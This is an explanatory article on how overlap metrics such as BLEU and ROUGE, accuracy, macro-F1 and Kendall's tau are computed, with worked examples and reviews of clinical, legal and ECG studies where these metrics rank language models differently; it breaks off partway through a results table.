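# When text-generation scores and task accuracy disagree: evaluating fine-tuned language models on narrow tasks

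## How overlap scores and accuracy are calculated

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on examples from one task or domain. A hospital, for instance, might train a general-purpose model on several thousand of its own radiology reports. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the words of the example answers more probable. In a narrow domain, the hospital usually has two kinds of test for checking whether the new model is better than the old one.

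In a labelling task, the model reads a report and picks a label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia present" or "pneumonia absent", and the testers count how often it picks the right one. In a writing task, the model writes a sentence summing up the findings, and the testers measure how much wording it shares with the sentence a radiologist wrote for the same case. Suppose the hospital runs both tests on the original model and the fine-tuned one, and the fine-tuned model scores much higher on writing but slightly lower on labelling. This is a ranking reversal, in which two measures put the same models in different orders. Published evaluations contain reversals too. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025), one prompted model was better than another at spotting errors in clinical notes but scored lower on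 the text of its corrections.

The arithmetic behind both tables is simple enough to do by hand.

### References, tokens and n-grams

To score a writing task, testers compare the model's output with a reference, which is a human-written or otherwise approved answer. An overlap score measures how many words or word sequences the two texts share. In *Evaluation of Text Generation*, Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) describe metrics of this kind as comparing machine text with human text based on the same input. They say such metrics are popular because human evaluation, though still the gold standard, is too expensive for measuring day-to-day progress.

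Before counting, a program splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An n-gram is n tokens in a row, so a unigram is a single token and a bigram is two neighbouring tokens.

Take this reference, from a radiologist:

> The chest X-ray shows no evidence of pneumonia.

And two outputs, from two different models:

> A: The chest X-ray shows evidence of pneumonia.
>
> B: Lungs are clear, without signs of infection.

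Output A is the reference without the word "no". Output B shares almost none of the reference's wording but agrees with it about the patient. When the text is lowercased, punctuation is removed and "x-ray" is counted as one token, the reference has 8 tokens and each output has 7.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to score machine translations against one or more reference translations. It is based on precision, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in a reference.

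Plain precision is easy to cheat. An output consisting of "pneumonia pneumonia pneumonia" would score 3 out of 3 on unigrams, since every one of its words occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. The repeated "pneumonia" then scores 1 out of 3. In the notation of Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020), in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, lightly simplified, the clipped precision for n-grams of length n is

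$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{\text{outputs}} \sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \text{highest count of } g \text{ in any one reference}\big)}{\sum_{\text{outputs}} \sum_{g} \text{count of } g \text{ in output}}$$

where g runs over the distinct n-grams of the output. BLEU-4, the usual version, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

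$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the output is longer than the reference} \\ e^{\,1 - r/p} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the length of the reference and p is the length of the output. Without the brevity penalty, a model could raise its precision by writing very little. The two-word output "of pneumonia" has perfect unigram and bigram precision against the radiologist's sentence, but its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 8/2), or about 0.05.

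The counts for the two X-ray outputs are as follows.

| n | A: n-grams in output | A: found in reference | A: precision | B: n-grams in output | B: found in reference | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Every word of A is in the reference, so its unigram precision is 1. The missing "no" lowers only the precisions for longer n-grams, because one bigram ("shows evidence"), two trigrams and three 4-grams span the gap and don't match the reference. The product of the four precisions is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. A is one token shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e to the power 1 − 8/7, or 0.867. Multiplying 0.595 by 0.867 gives a BLEU-4 of about 0.52.

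B shares only the token "of" with the reference, so its unigram precision is 1/7 and its bigram, trigram and 4-gram precisions are 0. The geometric mean of the four is therefore 0, and so is B's BLEU-4, regardless of the brevity penalty.

That zero is partly a result of using BLEU on a single sentence. The formula sums counts over all outputs in the test set before dividing, so Sai and colleagues call BLEU a corpus-level metric. If one model had written both A and B, for two cases with the same reference sentence, the pooled precisions would be 8/14, 5/12, 3/10 and 1/8, and the corpus BLEU would be about 0.27. B's zeros would lower the score but not reduce it to zero. For scoring single sentences, a smoothed variant called SentBLEU avoids this problem. Many papers also multiply BLEU by 100, so 0.52 appears as 52.

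Tokenisation can have a surprisingly large effect on BLEU. If the program splits "x-ray" into "x", "-" and "ray", A's BLEU-4 rises from 0.52 to 0.67, even though the output is the same. The two extra tokens add matching n-grams, so the n-grams broken by the missing "no" make up a smaller share of the total. A standard version called sacreBLEU uses a fixed tokenisation so that scores from different papers are comparable.

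### ROUGE

Two years after BLEU, *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a package of measures for evaluating automatic summaries. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Like BLEU, it was meant to reduce human work. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of the summaries from one year's Document Understanding Conference, a summarization competition, would take more than 3,000 hours.

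BLEU divides the matches by the length of the output. ROUGE-N, as Lin defined it, divides them by the length of the reference, which makes it a recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 uses unigrams and ROUGE-2 uses bigrams. Papers on language models now often report an F1 version instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With m matching n-grams, this comes to

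$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{\text{n-grams in output} + \text{n-grams in reference}}$$

All 7 unigrams in output A appear in the reference, which has 8. Precision is 7/7, recall is 7/8, and ROUGE-1 F1 is 14/15, or 0.93. Five bigrams match, out of 6 in the output and 7 in the reference, so ROUGE-2 F1 is 10/13, or 0.77. In output B, only "of" matches, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 2/15, or 0.13, and ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.

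ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the LCS length divided by the output's length, recall is the LCS length divided by the reference's length, and a weight β sets the balance between them:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R_{lcs}\,P_{lcs}}{R_{lcs} + \beta^2 P_{lcs}}$$

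Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2 because each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L with β = 1 scores them 0.75 and 0.50, because the first has three of the reference's words in order and the second only two. But ROUGE-L also gives "the gunman police killed" 0.50, even though it contains two of the reference's bigrams, because the longest common subsequence can include only one of them.

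All 7 tokens of output A appear in the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L with β = 1 is 0.93, the same as its ROUGE-1. Output B scores 0.13 on both. The value of β is worth checking in any published table. The Document Understanding Conference organisers set it so high that only recall counted, which would give A a score of 0.875.

When a test set has several references per item, ROUGE compares the output with each and keeps the highest score. If a second radiologist had written "Lungs clear, no sign of infection" for the same X-ray, B would share four tokens with that sentence, and its ROUGE-1 F1 would rise from 0.13 to 0.62.

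BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) also computes precision, recall and F1, but it uses similarity instead of exact matching. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, comparing vectors that a language model computes for each token in its context.

BLEU was proposed for translation and ROUGE for summaries, but researchers soon used both for other tasks. Sai and colleagues list summaries, dialogue, image captions, question answering, question generation and descriptions of data tables as later uses of BLEU. Both formulas use only the model's output and the references, not its input, so anyone can apply them to a new task without changing the code.

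### Accuracy, exact match and macro-F1

Task accuracy is the share of test items on which the model gives the correct label or choice:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct items}}{\text{all items}}$$

The correct label for the chest X-ray is "pneumonia absent". Output A reports evidence of pneumonia, which corresponds to "pneumonia present", so it scores 0. Output B reports clear lungs and no infection, which corresponds to "pneumonia absent", so it scores 1. A radiologist, a keyword rule or a second model has to convert each sentence to a label. In a pure labelling task, the model outputs the label itself, so no conversion is needed. Both cases are outcome scoring, which measures whether the output accomplishes the task, regardless of its wording.

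| Score | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.52 | 0 |
| Label "pneumonia absent" | 0 | 1 |

A model that always wrote like A would top the hospital's writing table and get every pneumonia-free case wrong.

When answers are short strings rather than labels from a list, testers often use exact match. In *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of reading questions with short answers, exact match is the percentage of predictions that match an approved answer exactly, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Other projects are stricter. In *Using Large Language Models for education managements in Vietnamese with low resources* (2025), one wrong character gives a score of 0, as does any answer to a question that the text cannot answer. Outputs A and B would both get an exact match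 of 0 against the radiologist's full sentence.

Exact match is usually reported with token-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. One annotator for *SQuAD* might answer "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. After "the" is removed, the longer answer has four tokens, two of which match, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. In *SQuAD*, one human's answers scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 against other people's, and most of the mismatches came from extra or missing phrases like these, not from real disagreement. Apart from its treatment of articles, token F1 on a short answer is the same calculation as ROUGE-1 F1, so it belongs with the overlap scores, although it often appears in the same column of a table as accuracy.

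Macro-F1 shares the name F1 but counts test items, not tokens. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items truly carrying the label that the model finds. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives the common definition of macro-F1 as the plain average of the F1 scores of the n labels:

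$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2\,P_i R_i}{P_i + R_i}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Accuracy gives each item equal weight, so common labels dominate it. In a set of 100 X-ray reports, 10 of which show pneumonia, a labeller that always answers "absent" has an accuracy of 0.90. Its F1 is 0.95 on "absent" and 0 on "present", so its macro-F1 is 0.47. A second labeller finds 8 of the 10 pneumonias and raises 12 false alarms. Its accuracy is lower, at 0.86, but its F1 is 0.92 on "absent" and 0.53 on "present", so its macro-F1 is 0.73. The first labeller ranks higher on accuracy and the second on macro-F1, even though wording plays no part in this example.

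A second formula is also called macro-F1. It averages precision and recall over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. For the second labeller it gives 0.75 instead of 0.73, but Opitz cites a proof that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label.

### Kendall's tau

So far the scores apply to outputs or to single models. To express how far two score tables agree on the order of several models, researchers often use Kendall's tau, a statistic from 1938. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both measures prefer the same one. If they do, the pair is concordant, and if they prefer different ones it is discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

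$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The value runs from −1, where one order is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, where the orders are identical. Chance would give 0 on average.

Suppose four models have accuracies of 0.91, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, and ROUGE-L scores, in the same order, of 0.41, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.39. The four models form six pairs. Accuracy and ROUGE-L rank the first and second models in opposite orders, and also the first and third, but they rank the other four pairs the same way. Kendall's tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

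Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that both measures rank alike, expresses the same fact more directly. Here it is 4/6. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that pairwise accuracy and tau are equivalent up to a change of scale. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

The number of models limits the values tau can take. The hospital compared two models, which make one pair, so its tau can only be 1 or −1. Its reversal gives −1, the lowest possible value, from a single comparison. Even 14 translation systems make only 91 pairs, so tau has 92 possible values. When Thompson and colleagues scored 21 translation metrics by pairwise accuracy against human judgements of 14 systems, the metrics received only 11 distinct scores.

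The same statistic can also be calculated over single outputs. In a system-level correlation, each data point is one model's average score over the whole test set. In an item-level correlation, each data point is one output, so the correlation measures how closely the metric and the human raters agree on the order of individual outputs. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) notes that ties are very rare at the system level. Single outputs often tie, for instance when raters find no error in either of two translations.

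Ties are neither concordant nor discordant, and the variants of tau differ mainly in how they treat them. Tau-a divides C − D by the number of all pairs, tied or not, so that it cannot reach 1 when ties are present. Tau-b shrinks the denominator to compensate:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}}$$

where T_x is the number of pairs tied only on the first measure and T_y the number tied only on the second. Deutsch and colleagues give a small case in which the choice matters. Human raters score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie and swaps the last two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets the order of every untied pair right but misses all six ties. Tau-a prefers the second metric, 0.60 to 0.47. Tau-b puts the first ahead by a hair, 0.78 to 0.77.

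## Three expert-domain studies in which the rankings differ

The hospital's reversal is invented, but three published studies, on clinical notes, Indian court judgments and electrocardiography, contain real reversals. Each study scores the same models on picking the right answer and on wording. In each, human experts either did the task themselves or graded the models' answers. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so newer scores appear below where a source gives them.

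### Clinical notes with one planted error

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can proofread clinical notes. Each of its 3,848 texts is correct or contains exactly one error, which may be in the diagnosis, the next step in management, the treatment, the drug or the organism behind an infection. Most of the texts come from medical board exam questions. Annotators wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient story from each question. The other 488 are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students planted errors in half of those, and each error had to contradict at least two other passages in the note.

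The test set has 925 notes, 475 of which contain an error. For each note, the model must decide whether there is an error, give the number of the sentence that contains it, and write a corrected sentence. Accuracy measures the first two steps. For the third, Ben Abacha and colleagues compare the corrected sentence with a reference and average three scores: ROUGE-1, BERTScore, and BLEURT, which comes from a language model trained to imitate human ratings. They compute this correction score only for notes where both the reference and the model supply a correction. Flagging an error in a correct note or missing a real error therefore lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't affect its correction score.

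| | Error-flag accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| o1-mini | 69.1% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 65.7% | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.9% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3 | 52.8% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
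| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

(These are the results with the plain prompt. For GPT-4o, Ben Abacha and colleagues print a correction score of 0.47, but its three component scores average 0.56.)

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at detecting whether a note had an error, and also at finding the sentence that contained it, where it scored 65.6%. Its correction score was the lowest, just below that of Phi-3, a small model that did little better than chance at detection. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, was a few points behind Claude at detection and far ahead of every other model at correction.

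Most of the disagreement comes from Claude. Kendall's tau between flag accuracy and ROUGE-1 is 0.33 over the nine models, and 0.71 without Claude.

Accuracy on this task mixes two abilities, catching errors and leaving sound notes alone. Ben Abacha and colleagues report the share of errors caught for each error type, and from those shares and the overall accuracy one can work back to the counts:

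| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged (475 notes with an error) | 297 (63%) | 452 (95%) |
| Right sentence found (same 475 notes) | 255 (54%) | 396 (83%) |
| False alarms (450 sound notes) | 98 (22%) | 278 (62%) |

o1-preview caught nearly every error but also flagged most of the error-free notes, while Claude was much more cautious. On the notes that contained an error, o1-preview was better than Claude at detecting, locating and correcting it. Claude ranks first in accuracy only because accuracy also counts the 450 error-free notes, which the correction score ignores, so part of the reversal has nothing to do with wording.

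The ranking also depends on the kind of note. On the exam-based notes, o1-preview led on both measures, with 72.9% flag accuracy to Claude's 67.5%. On the hospital notes, its flag accuracy fell to 57.6% and Claude's rose to 75.0%. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that during training the models had seen material like the exam notes, which derive from public texts, but nothing like the private hospital notes.

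None of this explains why Claude's correction score was so low. When it flagged a real error, it found the right sentence 86% of the time, compared with 88% for o1-preview, so it wasn't correcting the wrong sentence much more often. The sample outputs in the paper suggest that the length of its corrections lowered the score. In one note, about a 4-year-old boy with repeated bacterial infections and no measurable antibodies, the planted error is the name of his immune disorder. The reference correction gives the diagnosis as Bruton agammaglobulinemia. GPT-4, GPT-4o and both o1 models returned the reference sentence with "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" in its place, another name for the same disease. Sixteen of the sentence's 17 words match, so the ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.94.

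Claude wrote the same sentence as the others and then explained where the error was and why. The first 28 words of its explanation alone lower ROUGE-1 from 0.94 to 0.52, because every extra word reduces precision. Doctors might well prefer the explanation, but it lowers the score as a mistake would.

Synonyms distort word-overlap scores more when the correction is short. In an example from one of the prompts, the erroneous note says "Methotrexate is given" and the reference correction is "Prednisone is given". A correct answer that used a brand name for prednisone would match two of the reference's three words, the same number as the uncorrected sentence.

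Some of Claude's corrections were also clearly wrong. In a note about a baseball pitcher who collapsed during a game, the planted error is a diagnosis of aortic stenosis instead of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The two o1 models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced the reference word for word. Claude left the wrong diagnosis in place and rewrote a different sentence to fit it, changing the note's finding of no heart murmur to a murmur. The paper doesn't report how many of Claude's corrections a doctor would accept, so the share of its low score that comes from phrasing is unknown.

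Two doctors did the same task on 569 of the 925 notes, and their ranking also depended on the measure. Doctor 1 was eight points better at flagging errors, but Doctor 2 had a much higher correction score, 0.71 against 0.45. Doctor 1 wrote longer corrections and rephrased more. For the boy with the immune disorder, Doctor 1 wrote that the differential diagnosis included a related disease and that the boy needed further tests, while Doctor 2 copied the original sentence and changed the diagnosis. For the pitcher, both gave the correct diagnosis, but Doctor 1 listed the findings in a different order. The reversal was limited, since the doctors were almost level at finding the erroneous sentence (65.9% and 66.8%), and on the hospital notes Doctor 2 was ahead on both measures.

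Ben Abacha and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the difficulty of writing corrections and partly to metrics that miss medical synonyms. The doctors' results support the second explanation, since a score that puts a practising doctor below GPT-4o-mini is probably measuring something besides medical skill.

### Indian court judgments

The task in *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is to read an Indian court case, predict whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal, and explain the prediction. The dataset, PredEx, has 15,222 cases from the Supreme Court of India and various High Courts, split into 12,178 for training and 3,044 for testing. Exactly half of the test appeals succeeded, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The reference explanations consist of passages that law students marked in each judgment as containing the judge's reasoning, without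 adding their own.

Nigam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on examples that pair an instruction with the desired answer, a method called instruction tuning. They asked the original and tuned models for a verdict and an explanation. One of the paper's authors, a senior legal expert, rated 50 explanations per model from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 5 (completely accurate and possibly better than the expert's). They repeated the comparison on 54 cases from an older collection, ILDC, for which legal experts had written explanations.

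| | Verdict accuracy | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Mean expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PredEx** | | | | | |
| Gemini Pro | 50.8% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.3% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 3.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 52.2% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 2.84 |
| **ILDC** | | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.6% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 3.30 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 57.4% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 3.65 |

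On PredEx, tuning raised ROUGE-1 by more than half, doubled ROUGE-L and quadrupled BLEU. BERTScore, which is meant to depend less on exact wording, rose from 0.62 to 0.69. But the tuned model got only about 60 more verdicts right out of 3,044, leaving its accuracy two points above 50%. The expert also rated its explanations slightly lower. The number rated 4 or 5 fell from 15 to 14, and the number rated 1 or 2 rose from 13 to 18.

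Two other experiments in the paper make the verdict results look worse. When Nigam and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, with no explanation, the original Llama-2-7B scored 57.3% and the tuned versions scored about 52%. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that only classifies text, reached 78.2% after training on the same cases. So the case files contain enough information to predict most verdicts, and the tuned Llama model didn't learn to use it. One handicap was that Nigam and colleagues tuned it on only the last 1,000 words of each case, while RoBERTa read the whole file in overlapping chunks.

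Overlap could rise so much without better verdicts partly because the reference text consists of sentences from the judgment itself. A model that learns to write like an Indian judge, or to copy from the case file, will share many words with the reference whether or not it gets the outcome right.

Nigam and colleagues present the tuned model as a success, with fewer invented facts and better explanations overall. They also acknowledge that it lacked detailed knowledge of Indian law and often produced truncated or repetitive answers, which they attribute to a 512-token output limit. Truncation could lower an expert's rating without lowering the overlap scores much, since a half-finished explanation in the right style still matches a lot of the reference.

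On ILDC, the tuned model improved on everything in the table, with 31 correct verdicts instead of 23, more overlap and a higher rating. The higher rating is uncertain, though. The table's ratings come from the counts of each score from 1 to 5, but Nigam and colleagues also print averages, which agree with the counts on PredEx but put the original model ahead on ILDC, 3.65 to 3.30. One of their two tables must have its rows swapped. The counts fit better with what they write about the tuned model, but if the printed averages are right, the expert preferred the original model on both sets of cases.

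Newer systems score much higher on the verdicts. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 81.5 out of 100 on the PredEx test cases with GPT-4o mini, and 76.7 with Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of the model that Nigam and colleagues tuned. But these scores come from an easier version of the task, closer to reading a verdict than predicting one, because the system first pulls the court's own ruling out of the case file and then compares it with what the appellant wanted.

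Nair and Anish had three practising advocates rate the explanations for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked the facts to the outcome. They did not rely on overlap scores because their system writes under fixed headings such as facts, legal issues and reasoning, and they considered reference-based metrics less reliable for text laid out so differently from the references.

### Questions about electrocardiograms

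The third study, *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025), uses the most measures of the three. It examines whether a hospital could run its own specialist model for electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, instead of sending questions to a commercial one. The researchers took the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and specialised each in two ways.

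Ahrens and colleagues adapted two Llama models in two ways. For fine-tuning, they trained the models on question-and-answer pairs that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote from the medical literature. For retrieval, they left the weights unchanged and used a search program to find relevant passages in the same literature and add them to the prompt. They compared the resulting four systems with the two original Llama models and with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

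They tested the seven systems in four ways:

- multiple-choice questions, including a set of 534 that a human expert had checked;
- overlap between free-text answers and references, by BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore;
- a model judge, DeepSeek R1, which marked answers to 417 questions as correct or incorrect and could see the passage each question came from;
- a cardiologist, who set 50 new questions and graded the answers as correct, correct but incomplete, partially incorrect or incorrect.

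The last two columns of the table show ranks. Systems share a rank when the differences between them were too small to be statistically reliable.

| | Multiple choice | ROUGE-1 F1 | Rank, model judge | Rank, cardiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 0.43 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 70B with retrieval | 86.5% | 0.26 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 8B with retrieval | 85.0% | 0.35 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 0.41 | 5 | 5.5 |
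| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 81.7% | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 70B | 81.5% | 0.39 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 8B | 73.0% | 0.35 | 7 | 5.5 |

Multiple-choice and ROUGE-1 rankings are almost uncorrelated here (Kendall's tau is 0.05). The clearest example is the 70B model with retrieval, which came second on all three multiple-choice sets (though a summary table in the paper lists it third), last on every overlap score, and joint first in the cardiologist's ranking.

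Length is again the likely reason. The appendix splits ROUGE-1 into precision and recall. The 70B model with retrieval has the highest recall of the seven systems (0.55) and the lowest precision (0.17). For a single answer, recall divided by precision is the length of the output divided by the length of the reference, so these figures suggest answers roughly three times as long as the references. The fine-tuned 70B model has a recall of 0.47 and a precision of 0.43, which suggests answers of about the same length as the references. If Ahrens and colleagues had reported ROUGE-1 as recall, as Lin first defined it, the 70B model with retrieval would have ranked first instead of last.

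The fine-tuned 70B model beat Claude Sonnet 3.7 on every overlap score and, by six and a half points, on multiple choice, but Claude did better with the model judge and the cardiologist. Ahrens and colleagues compared the systems by their median rank over the four kinds of test, which gives the overlap scores as much weight as the cardiologist's evaluation. The fine-tuned model won, with a median rank of 1.5 to Claude's 2.5.

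The source of the questions seems to matter a lot. Ahrens and colleagues generated the multiple-choice questions, the free-text references and the training examples from the same literature, in nearly the same way. Ten of the cardiologist's 50 questions asked for plain facts, like the training examples, and on those the fine-tuned models did as well as the originals or better. The other 40 asked for lists or for relationships between several findings, and on those the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the originals and gave more answers that were completely wrong. These questions were also harder to read, averaging 21.9 on the Flesch scale, where lower means harder, against 30.3 for the training examples. The models with retrieval did as well as Claude on them.

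Ahrens and colleagues read the results as evidence that fine-tuning can add knowledge, and the 8B model's rise from 73.0% to 84.3% on expert-checked questions is a real gain on an outcome measure. But they say that overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE can, on their own, reveal a change of style but not confirm better knowledge. They consider these scores less reliable for models like Claude, which phrase correct answers in their own way.

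How far can one trust the model judge? To check it, Ahrens and colleagues gave 20 of the answers it had marked to a human expert:

| Judge's mark | Expert: correct | Expert: partially correct | Expert: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (13 answers) | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect (7 answers) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The judge and the expert agreed on 16 of the 20 answers, or 80%. In all four disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the expert accepted at least in part. If this holds more generally, the judge is too strict, and its "correct" marks are more reliable than its "incorrect" ones. But the check is very small, and all 20 answers came from one fine-tuned 8B model, whose answers resemble the references. It doesn't show whether the judge was equally strict with longer answers from Claude or from the models with retrieval, which one would need to know to trust its ranking of the seven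 systems.

### How often the two orders agree

This section includes these three studies because each contains a reversal, so they don't show that reversals are typical. Three other studies, not chosen for that reason, also report both text-generation scores and task accuracy.

*MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) reuses the exam-based notes from MEDEC, leaving out 139 of the 597 test notes for problems such as ambiguous errors, and adds a similar Japanese set built from Japan's medical licensing exam. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test in English, Chinese and Arabic. It covers ten types of error, and two clinicians reviewed every item. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to rate scientific articles and comment on them as experts do. The table below gives Kendall's tau between each study's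 main outcome measure and ROUGE-1, calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Systems compared | Outcome measure | Tau with ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC | 9 | error-flag accuracy | 0.33 |
| ECG-LLM | 7 | multiple-choice accuracy | 0.05 |
| MedRECT, Japanese | 17 | error-detection F1 | 0.87 |
| MedRECT, English | 17 | error-detection F1 | 0.52 |
| MedErrBench, English | 14 | error-detection accuracy | 0.53 |
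| MedErrBench, Chinese | 14 | error-detection accuracy | 0.53 |
| MedErrBench, Arabic | 14 | error-detection accuracy | 0.42 |
| Peer review | 8 | rating accuracy | −0.64 |

On the medical error tests, the two rankings mostly agree. In MedRECT's Japanese set, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first at both detecting errors (F1 of 0.795) and correcting them. In the English set, o3 ranked first at detection and GPT-5 at correction, but both models were near the top on each measure.

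Newer models also do much better on these notes than the models in the MEDEC study. GPT-5 found the erroneous sentence in 96.3% of the English notes that had one, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 84.0%. Detecting which notes contain errors has improved less than these figures suggest. GPT-5 got an F1 of 0.82 in English and 0.76 in Japanese, while a program that flagged every note as wrong would get 0.69 and 0.71.

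Two choices by Iwase and colleagues bring the rankings closer together. Their prompt told the models to return only the corrected sentence, without explanation, which prevents the habit that lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores so much in MEDEC. They also scored the correction as 0 when a model missed an error, instead of leaving it out, so poor detection lowers the correction score too. Ma and colleagues note that their own scoring gives a perfect 1 when a note is sound and the model rightly offers no correction, which favors models that rarely flag anything. The three studies of the same task thus average correction scores over three different sets of notes, and a change of rule alone could move a model up or down the table.

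In MedErrBench, the rankings for error detection and correction agree only partly. In English, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5 was first on every measure. In Chinese it was still first at detection, with 75.0%, but DeepSeek-V3 wrote the corrections closest to the references while detecting only 65.0% of cases correctly. In Arabic, DeepSeek-R1 led detection and DeepSeek-V3 again led correction. Ma and colleagues also had a clinician grade 50 Chinese outputs from two weaker models. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.52 and GPT-4o-mini 0.17. Their ROUGE-1 overlap scores, 0.57 and 0.24, put them in the same order, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence that the measures agree.

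MedRECT also includes a fine-tuned model, with results a little like those in PredEx. Iwase and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 7,977 error-correction examples in Japanese and English. Its average similarity to the references rose by 17% in Japanese and 20% in English, and its accuracy at finding the erroneous sentence rose by 7 to 9 points. Its ability to tell whether there was an error didn't clearly change. On the original MEDEC scoring, the tuned model beat both doctors at finding the sentence and matching the reference correction, but did worse than both at deciding whether a note had an error (62.0% against 81.3% and 68.9%). Like o1-preview, it raised too many false alarms.

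The peer-review study is the outlier in the table and has the strongest reversal. Its data come from H1 Connect, a website where invited biomedical researchers recommend published articles. Each recommendation has a rating (good, very good or exceptional), one or more classification codes such as "New Finding", and a short written comment. Wu and colleagues gave models the abstracts of 3,000 articles, about a third with each rating, and asked for all three. They scored ratings by accuracy, comments by BLEU and ROUGE, and codes by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of codes that the model and the expert both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. The table shows some of the results for prompts that contained the same six worked examples each time, with a fine-tuned model in the last row.

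| | Rating accuracy | Codes (Jaccard) | Comments (ROUGE-1) | Comments (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.7% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
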